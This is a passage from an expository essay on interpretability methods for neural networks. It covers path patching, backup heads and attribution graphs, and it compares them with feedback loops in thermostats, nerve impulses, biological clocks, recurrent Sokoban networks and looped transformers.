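which is the interaction again. If B stands for the whole of the rest of the network, a disagreement between removing and restoring a component measures how much its effect depends on everything else.

Neither method shows the route by which a component affects the output, because changing an early component can change everything after it. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to test one route at a time. To find out whether head H directly affects a later head K:

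1. Run the original sentence and an altered one, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again, but let K receive what H produced on the altered sentence. Keep every other head before K at its original activation, so that the change cannot reach K through a third head.
3. Let everything after K run normally, and measure the change in the output.

### The circuit for indirect objects

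Wang and colleagues used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Over 100,000 examples, it gave the correct name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model gets only 79.7% of such prompts right. It probably uses a stricter test, such as requiring the correct name to beat every other token.)

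One simple way to do the task is to find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that together do roughly this.

| Class of heads | What they do |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
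| Induction | Detect the repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition | Bring this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

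The team found the heads in roughly the reverse of the order in which they act. Testing all 9,504 pairs of heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other would have been slow, so the team began by looking for heads that directly affect the output. Three raised the correct name's lead and two lowered it. The three that raised it attended mainly to the correct name, and when the team fed them other names, they copied those too.

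The team next looked for what directs the name movers' attention. A head calculates how relevant an earlier position is by comparing a query at the current position with a key at the earlier one. Path patching showed that four heads, called S-inhibition heads, affected the name movers' queries. When the team patched all four together, the name movers attended more to "John". The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect.

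The team then traced the position signal back to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in these heads' output from sentences with a different position signal reduced the correct name's lead at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The result is an unusually full account of organisation, covering which heads affect which, in what direction, at which word and through what information.

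### Backup heads and an incomplete circuit

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check for heads they had missed. They expected the circuit to fail, but the correct name's lead fell by only 5%. Using path patching, they then found eight other heads that directly affected the output. Four of these had behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while others had attended equally to both names or mainly to the wrong one.

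This is close to the case in which either part is enough. The layers of neurons may be another example. The model still performed well with any one layer after the first ablated, but it could not do the task with all the later layers ablated. Wang and colleagues did not investigate what these layers do.

The circuit kept 87% of the correct name's lead when everything outside its 26 heads was ablated. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, but it was easier to show that it was incomplete, because removing the name movers ruined its performance while the full model still worked. A circuit can therefore match the model when all of the circuit's parts are present, yet lack other parts that matter when some of those are removed.

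For this reason, Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the model and compared the results. The results stayed similar when they removed random heads or a whole class. But when they searched for the most damaging choice, they found sets of heads whose removal made the results differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the model's original lead. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not explain them. Testing one class at a time had therefore missed gaps in the organisation of even this circuit, the most detailed of its kind in a language model at the time.

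The circuit has since become a standard test for new methods. In 2025, Aaron Mueller and colleagues included the task in MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The most successful circuit-finding methods either used gradients to estimate the importance of many connections or trained a mask to select which components to keep. MIB separately tested methods for locating where a model represents a given variable, and in that test features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Most of the benchmark's circuit scores depend on how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, so a high-scoring circuit may still omit backup components.

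The circuit is also less useful for testing AI agents that do interpretability research because it is now well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of heads, though GPT-5 wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. An agent built on such a model may "discover" the same heads mostly by recalling them, not through its experiments.

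### Compensation without feedback

Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had developed backup heads because OpenAI trained it with dropout. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one partly compensated. Dropout may still encourage backups, but it cannot be the only cause.

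They also found that some late layers of neurons normally push down the score of the most likely token. This can soften the effect of an ablation even when no backup component takes over. Suppose earlier layers add 10 to a token's score and a later layer removes 40% of whatever they add, leaving 6. If an ablation halves the earlier contribution to 5, the later layer removes only 2, leaving 3. The final score therefore falls by 3, although the ablation removed 5.

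In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in a range of models and found that the rest of the network usually compensated for only part of the loss. The amount of compensation varied a great deal between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss. One cause of the compensation was a few neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and do less cancelling when the head is removed.

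Another cause was that a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it calculates the final scores. Imagine a stream that has 6 units in the direction of the correct answer and 8 in a direction at right angles to it. Its length is 10, so the answer's share after rescaling is 0.6. Removing a head that supplied 2 of the 6 units would reduce the share to 0.4 if the length stayed the same. But the length falls to about 8.9, so the share falls only to about 0.45, and the rescaling offsets about a quarter of the drop.

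Researchers call all of this self-repair, which makes it sound like feedback. But a single pass through a transformer contains no loops, so nothing returns to the ablated head. If an experimenter ablates a head in layer 9, a head in layer 10 may do something different because its input has changed. Altering the head in layer 10 leaves everything in layer 9 exactly as it was. Compensation needs only a chain with more than one route to the output. (When a model writes a long text, each new token does become part of the next input, but the backup heads act before there is any new token.)

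Whether an explanation should include backup heads depends on the behaviour it covers. An account of how the intact model predicts "Mary" can leave out those that contribute little to that prediction, but an account of why the model still predicts "Mary" after losing its name movers must include them.

### Attribution graphs

Whole attention heads are rather coarse parts, since a head may do different jobs on different inputs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for tracing interactions between much smaller features. The method uses transcoders, which predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input and can therefore stand in for the layer's calculation. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs the activations it receives.

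In the version Ameisen and colleagues used, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. If *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the stream at layer *i*, the features' activations there are

*a*<sub>*i*</sub> = JumpReLU(*E*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The prediction for layer *k* adds up contributions from the features at layers 1 to *k*:

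*ŷ*<sub>*k*</sub> = *D*<sub>1→*k*</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2→*k*</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *D*<sub>*k*→*k*</sub>*a*<sub>*k*</sub>.

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* much as it does for a sparse autoencoder.

Replacing all the layers of neurons with the transcoders gives a replacement model. The team built these for a small research model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest replacement for the small model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active for each token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, of which about 235 were active. The best replacement for the small model predicted the same next token as the original in half of the tests. The tests left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so they were harder than average.

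A model that is right half the time isn't a reliable guide to any particular answer. For each prompt, the team therefore added the transcoders' errors back in and fixed the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values in the original model. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly, but it would do so however bad the transcoders were, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

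The attribution graph for a prompt shows the tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the arrows between them. An arrow's strength is the activation of its source feature multiplied by a weight. The errors appear as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no arrows leading into them, so a researcher cannot trace a path back beyond them.

The arrows into a feature add up to its input, but the feature's threshold can still make their effects interact. If two arrows contribute 3 each and the threshold is 5, the feature's activation is 6 with both and 0 with either one alone. The graph shows two arrows of equal strength, and a reader cannot tell from those strengths that the feature needs both.

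Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Researchers prune the graph by calculating how much each node influences the output along all possible paths and removing the nodes with the least influence. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains about four-fifths of the behaviour that the full graph explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand. For example, in a graph about acronyms, they combined three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts into one node, because only the initial D mattered there.

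### How a language model adds 36 and 59

One of the clearest graphs shows how Haiku completes "36+59=". Some features respond to a first number ending in 6 and others to a second number ending in 9. Together they activate a feature for that combination of digits, which supports sums ending in 5. Other features respond to the approximate size of the two numbers and support sums of around 92. Neither path can give the answer alone, since many numbers end in 5 and several are close to 92, but only 95 fits both well.

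The intermediate feature for "6 and 9" is there for a mathematical reason. Let *s*(*a*, *b*) be the input to a feature when the two numbers are *a* and *b*. If each number contributes separately, the interaction between them is zero, and so

*s*(1, 4) + *s*(2, 3) = *s*(1, 3) + *s*(2, 4).

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for both pairs on the left. If it is, at least one pair on the right must also exceed the threshold, even though those pairs sum to 4 and 6. No feature can therefore recognise a sum in a single step from separate contributions, so the network needs intermediate features for particular combinations.

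To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of groups of features in Haiku itself. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit path and left the path for approximate size mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The results are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but the graph did not predict the exact answers.

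Across many prompts, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another correlated at 0.72 with the effects of ablating the first feature. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably accurate one layer later but much worse many layers later. The case studies were easier tests than they look, because the team usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

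A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of behaviour in Haiku. In its summary of the two papers, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic admits that developers still don't understand how models do most of what they do.

### What fixed attention leaves out

When attention patterns are held fixed, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". But it omits the main step in the mechanism, which is that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

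They had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They say the graphs are "essentially useless" in many cases like this. The indirect-object circuit would probably be one of them. Its S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention, so a graph with fixed attention would show "Mary" leading to "Mary", but not why the model didn't choose "John".

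Attention depends on the product of a query and a key, so explaining it means finding pairs of features that matter jointly. If two positions each have a hundred active features, a single head has 10,000 possible pairs. Later in 2025, Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for dividing attention scores among such pairs. Anthropic also released its tracing tools for use on open models and invited others to analyse graphs that its own researchers had not yet studied.

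Besides the omissions related to attention, the graphs normally leave out inactive features, even though an inactive feature can be the key to a behaviour. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress features for being unable to answer, so the model's willingness to answer a question about Michael Jordan depends partly on features that are inactive. Error nodes can also hide nearly all of a computation. When Haiku refused a request for malicious software written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

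The choice of transcoder can also alter the apparent organisation. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders that each covered one layer produced a path of seven steps, each a feature for Copenhagen. Transcoders that write to many layers replaced these with features in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the signal step by step, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

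### Building curve detectors by hand

An ablation leaves the rest of the network in place, including whatever the investigator doesn't understand. Building the mechanism from scratch, using only the explanation, is harder. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021) for part of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers introduced in 2014.

One of the network's early layers contains a family of neurons that respond to curves, each in a different orientation. In the layers before it, neurons that respond to simple edges feed neurons that respond to lines, and these feed early curve detectors. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the last step, in which a five-by-five grid of weights connects each early detector to each later one. When both prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later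 neuron responds most when there are short pieces of curve all along it. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

The team wrote a small program that set the weights of a new network by following this account instead of copying the trained values. The new network had hundreds of neurons in five layers. They then showed both networks artificial curves in a range of sizes and orientations, and the hand-built detectors responded much like the originals. The original circuit has about 50,000 weights, but the explanation fits in a few sentences because the same design recurs at every orientation.

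Kästner and Crook present this as a case of recomposition, and it is a stronger test than a set of ablations. The proposed parts and connections were enough to detect curves without any unexplained machinery, though the copy handled colours and textures less well than the original. The trained circuit also contains many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues could not identify. Circuits with different organisations can produce the same responses, as the two XOR designs show, but the team based its design on the trained weights, which makes a coincidental match much less likely.

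Anthropic's replacement models are a weaker kind of recomposition because their weights come from training. A replacement can therefore imitate a model successfully without anyone knowing how either of them works.

### Predicting what a network will do with new inputs

Kästner and Crook argue that to make a network safe, engineers need to know its functional organisation so that they can anticipate how it will respond to unfamiliar inputs. A network can receive far too many inputs for anyone to test them all. Methods that explain one output at a time can show which parts of an image or text affected that output, but not what the network would do with unfamiliar input.

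Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. If somebody sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook say that this finding made the mistake easy to explain and predict, and that ordinary testing would not have revealed it.

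A tester who happened to try a label would have found the mistake without looking inside the network, although the neurons give a good reason to try one. The mistake also becomes less common when the available captions are worded more carefully, so the neurons only partly explain it.

Wang and colleagues made a more direct prediction. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, then repeating both names should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives away the milk. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding text did not by itself cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also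 noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account of the circuit did not cover.

Some predictions can be made without knowing how a system is organised. Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best arrangement of agents for most of the cases held back from its training, without any information about what happens inside a language model. However, those cases were similar to its training cases, and Kästner and Crook are mainly concerned with cases that are not.

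Findings about a circuit also may not hold when the situation changes. What researchers had learned about a circuit in Chinchilla only partly held when they changed the format of the task. Kästner and Crook expect insights about one model to carry over to others, partly because systems that do the same difficult task efficiently may have to do it in similar ways. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model they had studied. A small set of heads again affected the output directly, but not all of them attended to the two names, and the team suspected that the heads were doing something more complicated.

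## Feedback, and subsystems inside larger systems

Effects move only forward through a single pass of a transformer. In a system with feedback, tracing effects can lead back to the part where the trace began, which may be doing something different by then. Most living things contain such loops, and so do AI systems when they run for more than one pass.

### Negative and positive feedback

Feedback is negative when a change in a part causes an effect that returns through the loop to oppose it. In the nineteenth century, Claude Bernard found that the liver turns stored glycogen into glucose whenever blood glucose falls, which raises it again. In 1929, Walter Cannon gave the name homeostasis to this ability to keep internal conditions steady. Feedback is positive when the returning effect reinforces the original change. For example, a microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up the amplified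 sound, which the system amplifies again until the loudspeaker howls.

A loop is negative if it has an odd number of links in which more of one thing leads to less of another, and positive if that number is even, including zero. The ring of three inverters, which never settles, is therefore negative, and the ring of two, which stores a bit, is positive.

Whether feedback steadies a system or makes it run away depends on the loop's strength and delay, as well as on whether the feedback is negative or positive. For example, a positive loop that returns half of every change only doubles the initial change, rather than making it grow without limit. A negative loop can keep a system swinging forever if the correction arrives late.

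### A thermostat that acts on old readings

Suppose a thermostat heats or cools a room in proportion to how far the temperature is from its target, but its sensor is one step behind. If *d*<sub>t</sub> is the number of degrees by which the room is too warm at step *t*, then

*d*<sub>t+1</sub> = *d*<sub>t</sub> − *kd*<sub>t−1</sub>,

where *k* is the strength of the correction. The table shows what happens if the room has been 8 degrees too warm for two steps.

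| Step | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 0 | −8 | −11.2 |
| 4 | −2 | −8 | −9.3 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 6 | −1 | 8 | 15.3 |
| 7 | 0 | 8 | 10.3 |

The swings die out when *k* is 0.5, go on for ever when *k* is 1, and grow when *k* is 1.2. The middle column shows why the room overshoots. At step 2 the room is at exactly the right temperature, but the thermostat is still acting on the reading of 8 from step 1, so it cools the room by another 8 degrees.

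Without the delay, the thermostat would use the current reading, the rule would be *d*<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − *k*)*d*<sub>t</sub>, and the room would settle in all three cases. With the delay, the swings change in size by a factor of √*k* at each step if *k* is more than ¼. If *k* is ¼ or less, the room returns to its target without overshooting.

The three rooms have the same parts and wiring. A diagram of any of them would show the room and the thermostat affecting each other, perhaps with a minus sign to mark the feedback as negative, but it would not show whether the temperature will settle, swing or get steadily worse.

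A real heater also has a maximum output. Suppose this one can change the temperature by at most 6 degrees a step. With *k* at 1.2, the swings then stop growing and approach the repeating pattern 6, 6, 0, −6, −6, 0, whether the room starts 8 degrees too warm or only 1. This pattern is a limit cycle, which means the system returns to it after a disturbance. With *k* at exactly 1 and no maximum output, the room has no limit cycle. If it starts 4 degrees too warm, it keeps swinging by 4 degrees, and any disturbance permanently changes the size of the swing.

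### Opening the loop

To predict what a loop will do, an investigator needs to know its strength and delay. Both are hard to measure while the loop is running, because the room's temperature changes what the thermostat does, which changes the temperature. One solution is to hold a variable fixed. An engineer could disconnect the sensor and make the thermostat read "1 degree too warm" whatever the room does. The room would then cool by *k* degrees at every step, and the wait before the cooling began would be the delay. The engineer could use these two numbers to calculate how the room will behave with the sensor reconnected.

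Physiologists did something similar to explain the nerve impulse. The inside of a resting nerve cell is electrically negative relative to the outside. If the voltage rises far enough, channels in the cell's membrane let in positively charged sodium, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels in a positive feedback loop. More slowly, the sodium channels close and other channels let potassium out, which brings the voltage down. The voltage is both a cause and an effect of these currents, and the impulse takes only a few thousandths of a second.

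Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley separated the currents using a voltage clamp, an electronic circuit that supplies whatever current it takes to keep the voltage at a chosen value. The supplied current balances the current through the membrane, so measuring one gives the other. They repeated this at many voltages and changed the amount of sodium outside the nerve, and so worked out how the sodium and potassium currents each depend on voltage and time. In 1952, they put the results together in an equation for the total current:

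*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *g*<sub>K</sub>*n*<sup>4</sup>(*V* − *V*<sub>K</sub>) + *g*<sub>Na</sub>*m*<sup>3</sup>*h*(*V* − *V*<sub>Na</sub>) + *g*<sub>L</sub>(*V* − *V*<sub>L</sub>).

Here *V* is the voltage and *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The last three terms are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and other ions that leak through. The numbers *n*, *m* and *h* vary with voltage and time, and determine how easily potassium and sodium get through. While the clamp holds *V* constant, d*V*/d*t* is zero, so the first term disappears, leaving only the currents through the membrane.

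Hodgkin and Huxley then let the voltage in their equations vary again and calculated an impulse much like a real one. They needed this step because a clamped nerve does not produce an impulse. Opening a loop removes the behaviour the investigator wants to explain, so the investigator has to put the measurements into a model of the complete loop. A clamp also opens only the loops that pass through the variable it holds constant.

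### Separating fast processes from slow ones

Sodium channels open faster than potassium channels do. A physiologist can therefore study the positive loop by itself during the first moments of an impulse, treating the slower changes as if they had not begun. This is enough to explain why a small push dies away while a slightly larger one sets off an impulse. Someone studying the slower part can assume that the fast process has already settled. This method applies Simon's distinction between the short run and the long run to processes instead of groups of parts.

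Bechtel describes the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's proposal that the way the brain processes language may divide in this way. Signals between distant areas are slow, so rapid processes may work best within one small region, while gathering information gradually may suit a wider network. If Deacon is right, a modeller could treat each small region as nearly settled when studying the exchanges between regions.

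The method fails when all the processes in a loop run at similar speeds. It fails for the thermostat because the room's temperature changes a lot during the delay, and neither the room nor the thermostat can settle before the other acts.

### Simulating a fly's clock

The daily rhythm of a fruit fly depends on a gene called *per*. The cell copies the gene into messenger RNA and uses the RNA to make a protein, PER, which moves into the nucleus and slows the copying of *per*. Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash proposed this negative feedback loop in 1990. Making and moving the protein takes time, so the feedback is delayed and the loop, like the thermostat, might settle or keep oscillating.

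Goldbeter's 1995 model represents the loop as five equations. The first describes how the amount of RNA, *M*, changes:

d*M*/d*t* = *v*<sub>s</sub>*K*<sup>*n*</sup>/(*K*<sup>*n*</sup> + *P*<sub>N</sub><sup>*n*</sup>) − *v*<sub>m</sub>*M*/(*K*<sub>m</sub> + *M*).

The first term is the rate at which the cell copies the gene, and the second is the rate at which the RNA breaks down. The top speed of copying is *v*<sub>s</sub>, and copying runs at half that speed when *P*<sub>N</sub>, the amount of PER in the nucleus, equals *K*. The number *n* sets how sharply copying slows as *P*<sub>N</sub> rises. If *n* is 4, doubling *P*<sub>N</sub> from *K* cuts copying from a half to a seventeenth of its top speed. Both terms have a maximum, as the heater does.

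When Goldbeter ran the equations forward, the RNA and the protein kept rising and falling, a constant interval apart. They also returned to the same rhythm after a disturbance, so the model had a limit cycle. This shows that the proposed loop could keep time, but not that flies keep time this way, since another loop might work equally well. Biologists soon found many more components of the fly's clock, and Goldbeter and others later built models that included them.

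Researchers can easily miss a rhythm if they are not looking for one. Bechtel complains that biologists often treat oscillations as noise and remove them by averaging over time or over many individuals. In the room with *k* at 1, the average deviation over a full cycle is zero, the same as in a room that never leaves its target.

### When the cause lies outside the subsystem

An embedded subsystem is a mechanism that is part of a larger one and is affected by the larger one's state. For example, the last reaction in the breakdown of sugar produces pyruvate, with the help of an enzyme called pyruvate kinase. The cell turns pyruvate into acetyl-CoA, which feeds the citric acid cycle. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that if the cell makes more acetyl-CoA than the cycle can use, the surplus inhibits pyruvate kinase and slows the production of pyruvate.

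Suppose, for illustration, that the enzyme's output is 12 − *S* units a minute, where *S* is the stock of acetyl-CoA. If the citric acid cycle uses 10 units a minute, the stock settles at 2 and the enzyme makes 10. If the cycle slows to 6 units a minute, the stock rises to 6 and the enzyme makes 6. A biochemist who measured only the subsystem that breaks down sugar would see its last reaction slow by 40%, although the enzyme and its supply of raw material had not changed.

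Sugar breakdown also contains loops of its own. In 1964, Britton Chance, Ronald Estabrook and A. Ghosh reported that the level of NADH, the hydrogen-carrying form of NAD<sup>+</sup>, rose and fell about once a minute in yeast extract. According to Bechtel, the loops responsible meet at phosphofructokinase, an early enzyme stimulated by its own products and inhibited by ATP. A change in the rate of sugar breakdown can therefore come from inside or outside the subsystem. To tell which, a biochemist could hold acetyl-CoA constant and see whether the change still occurs.

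Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that conditions which at first look like a mechanism's surroundings often turn out to belong to a larger organised system. This complicates decomposition, because the loops an investigator can see depend on where they draw the system's boundary. If they include only the breakdown of sugar, acetyl-CoA appears as an outside influence on pyruvate kinase, and they can see that it is part of a negative loop only when they include the cell's whole energy supply.

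### Whether the dynamics can explain without the parts

Goldbeter's model and Hodgkin and Huxley's are both what Bechtel and Abrahamsen call dynamic mechanistic explanations, because they combine laboratory findings about the parts with mathematical modelling. Bechtel admits that using such a model can look like deriving an event from a law of nature. He replies that each equation describes what particular parts do, and that biologists can check those parts with ordinary experiments. The calculation also has a different purpose, which is to test whether the proposed mechanism would produce the phenomenon.

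Some philosophers and psychologists think that the equations can explain a phenomenon without referring to its parts. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, describes their favourite example. Most people can wag both index fingers at the same low speed either as mirror images, both pointing inwards and then both outwards, or in parallel, like windscreen wipers. At a high speed, the parallel pattern changes into the mirror-image one.

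In 1985, Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with a single equation. If *φ* is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, then

d*φ*/d*t* = −*a* sin *φ* − 2*b* sin 2*φ*,

where the ratio *b*/*a* gets smaller as the fingers speed up. The mirror-image pattern is *φ* = 0° and the parallel pattern is *φ* = 180°. A small error *e* in the parallel pattern changes at a rate of about (*a* − 4*b*)*e*, so it shrinks if *b*/*a* is more than ¼ and grows if *b*/*a* is less. In the mirror-image pattern the rate is −(*a* + 4*b*)*e*, so errors shrink at any speed. The equation also correctly implies that the fingers will not go back to the parallel pattern when they slow down again, because the mirror-image pattern is stable at low speeds too.

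The equation has no terms for nerves or muscles. Variations of it describe the gaits of animals and even two people moving in time with each other, and its defenders think this generality makes it an explanation. Critics object that it only describes the behaviour. Defenders answer that it also predicts what would happen in untried conditions. Craver, quoted by Zednik, says prediction is not enough, because an explanation should also show why the relationship holds and when it would break down.

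Both sides seem partly right about the thermostat. Its equation explains why any loop of that form will have growing swings when *k* is more than 1, whatever it is made of. The shop whose manager forgot the crates already on order was unstable for much the same reason. But anyone who wants to stop the swings in a particular room has to know enough about the sensor and the heater to find out what sets *k* and causes the delay. Similarly, the finger equation gives a threshold of ¼ but does not show how an injury would affect *a* and *b*.

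Zednik thinks the finger example has misled philosophers about dynamical explanations in general. He discusses two other explanations that use the same mathematics to describe mechanisms, one of how infants reach for objects and one of how a simple simulated agent sorts objects into categories.

It can also be hard to say how much detail about the parts a model needs. Hodgkin and Huxley did not know about the gates that open and close the membrane's channels, and biologists only later matched *n*, *m* and *h* to features of those gates. Craver therefore thinks the model was at best a sketch of an explanation. Levy counts it as a mechanistic explanation, because it shows how the separate currents add up to the whole. Levy's view seems more reasonable for the shape of the impulse, since the equations produce that shape without reference to the gates. Craver's is stronger for questions such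 as why a particular poison blocks the sodium current but not the potassium one.

### Text that a model reads back in

A single pass through a standard transformer has no feedback, but a language model generates one token per pass and then takes that token as input, along with everything before it. An attention head can therefore affect the text, which can affect the same head on a later pass.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied this loop in a DeepSeek reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one right and one wrong solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so an explanation of a single pass covers less than a four-thousandth of the process.

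To measure how much a sentence mattered, the team restarted the model 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers. From the first set, they used only the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. Sentences containing a plan or a doubt about an earlier step changed the answers more than sentences containing a recalled fact or a calculation.

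An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. By that measure, calculations have the largest effect on the answer. But once the model has settled on a plan, it may be almost certain to do a particular calculation, in which case much of that effect is due to the plan.

In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first heading for 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the model's chance of reaching the right answer fell. In sentence 13, it started converting the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 hid that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

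Later, the conflict between 20 and the model's new answer of 19 led to a check of the arithmetic, which exposed the original mistake. This resembles negative feedback, since an error in the text led to more text that corrected it. Bogdan and colleagues traced these links by blocking attention to one sentence at a time and measuring the effect on later ones. The results correlated only weakly with those from the restarts, averaging 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention is meant to measure direct effects, while the restarts also include indirect ones. The team describes the work as preliminary, and its main results come from one model and ten problems.

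An attribution graph for the first word of sentence 13 might show why the model chose that word, but it could not show that the choice led to a different answer nearly thirty sentences later. The model never alters what it has written, so the sentences form a chain, and Bogdan and colleagues draw them as a graph without loops. The loop is in the network, because its parts act again for every token.

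### A network that plans by repetition

A recurrent network keeps an internal state from one step to the next, and its layers use both this state and the new input. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The network runs its three layers three times before each move. Its state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board.

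The team found that 59 of these channels, the path channels, store the network's plan. In one, for example, high activity at a square means that a box reaching that square will go right. To test this, the team opened the loop by setting a channel's stored value to zero and letting the network recalculate it from the current view of the board. The channel could still respond to the board but could not carry anything over from earlier. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, reduced the share by 41.3%.

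The plan grows with each repetition as one set of weights extends each path a square at a time, starting from the boxes and the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which the same weights pass back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another route can form. If two routes are equally good, the channels for different directions inhibit each other at the square where the routes divide, and a slight advantage for one soon shuts off the other. This is a positive feedback loop, like the toggle switch made from two genes. When the team removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

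As in the three rooms, the strength of the loop matters here even though the wiring stays the same. The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and long paths tended to fade on larger ones. The team got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4.

Someone who examined one run through the layers would see some activity spread to neighbouring squares, but might not recognise it as planning, because the route appears only after many repetitions. The weights, however, are the same in every repetition, so Taufeeque and colleagues could read the rule for extending a path directly from them. Feedback did not prevent them from decomposing the network, although they could not interpret 21 of the channels. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks that they had trained separately.

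### Looped transformers

Some newer language models, called looped transformers, run the same block of layers several times before they produce a token, feeding the block's output back in as its input. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four of them for up to 128 repetitions. In three, each layer in the block soon settled into its own state, which further repetitions hardly changed, so the model went through the same short cycle of states every time. The states of the fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting.

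Suppose, as a simplification, that each repetition multiplies the state by *ρ* and adds an input of 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2. If *ρ* is 1, it goes 1, 2, 3 and keeps growing. Blayney and colleagues trained a series of small looped models in which they set a number like *ρ* themselves. During training, the models used 8 repetitions on average and at most 16. The model with *ρ* at 0.25 remained stable far beyond that range. With *ρ* at 1, the state kept growing, and the predictions got worse beyond the training range.

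This case resembles the thermostat, but is less clear-cut. Each model was trained separately, so they differed in more than *ρ*, and the simple rule leaves out most of what the layers do. The rule does not apply to Ouro, because Ouro rescales its state as it runs.

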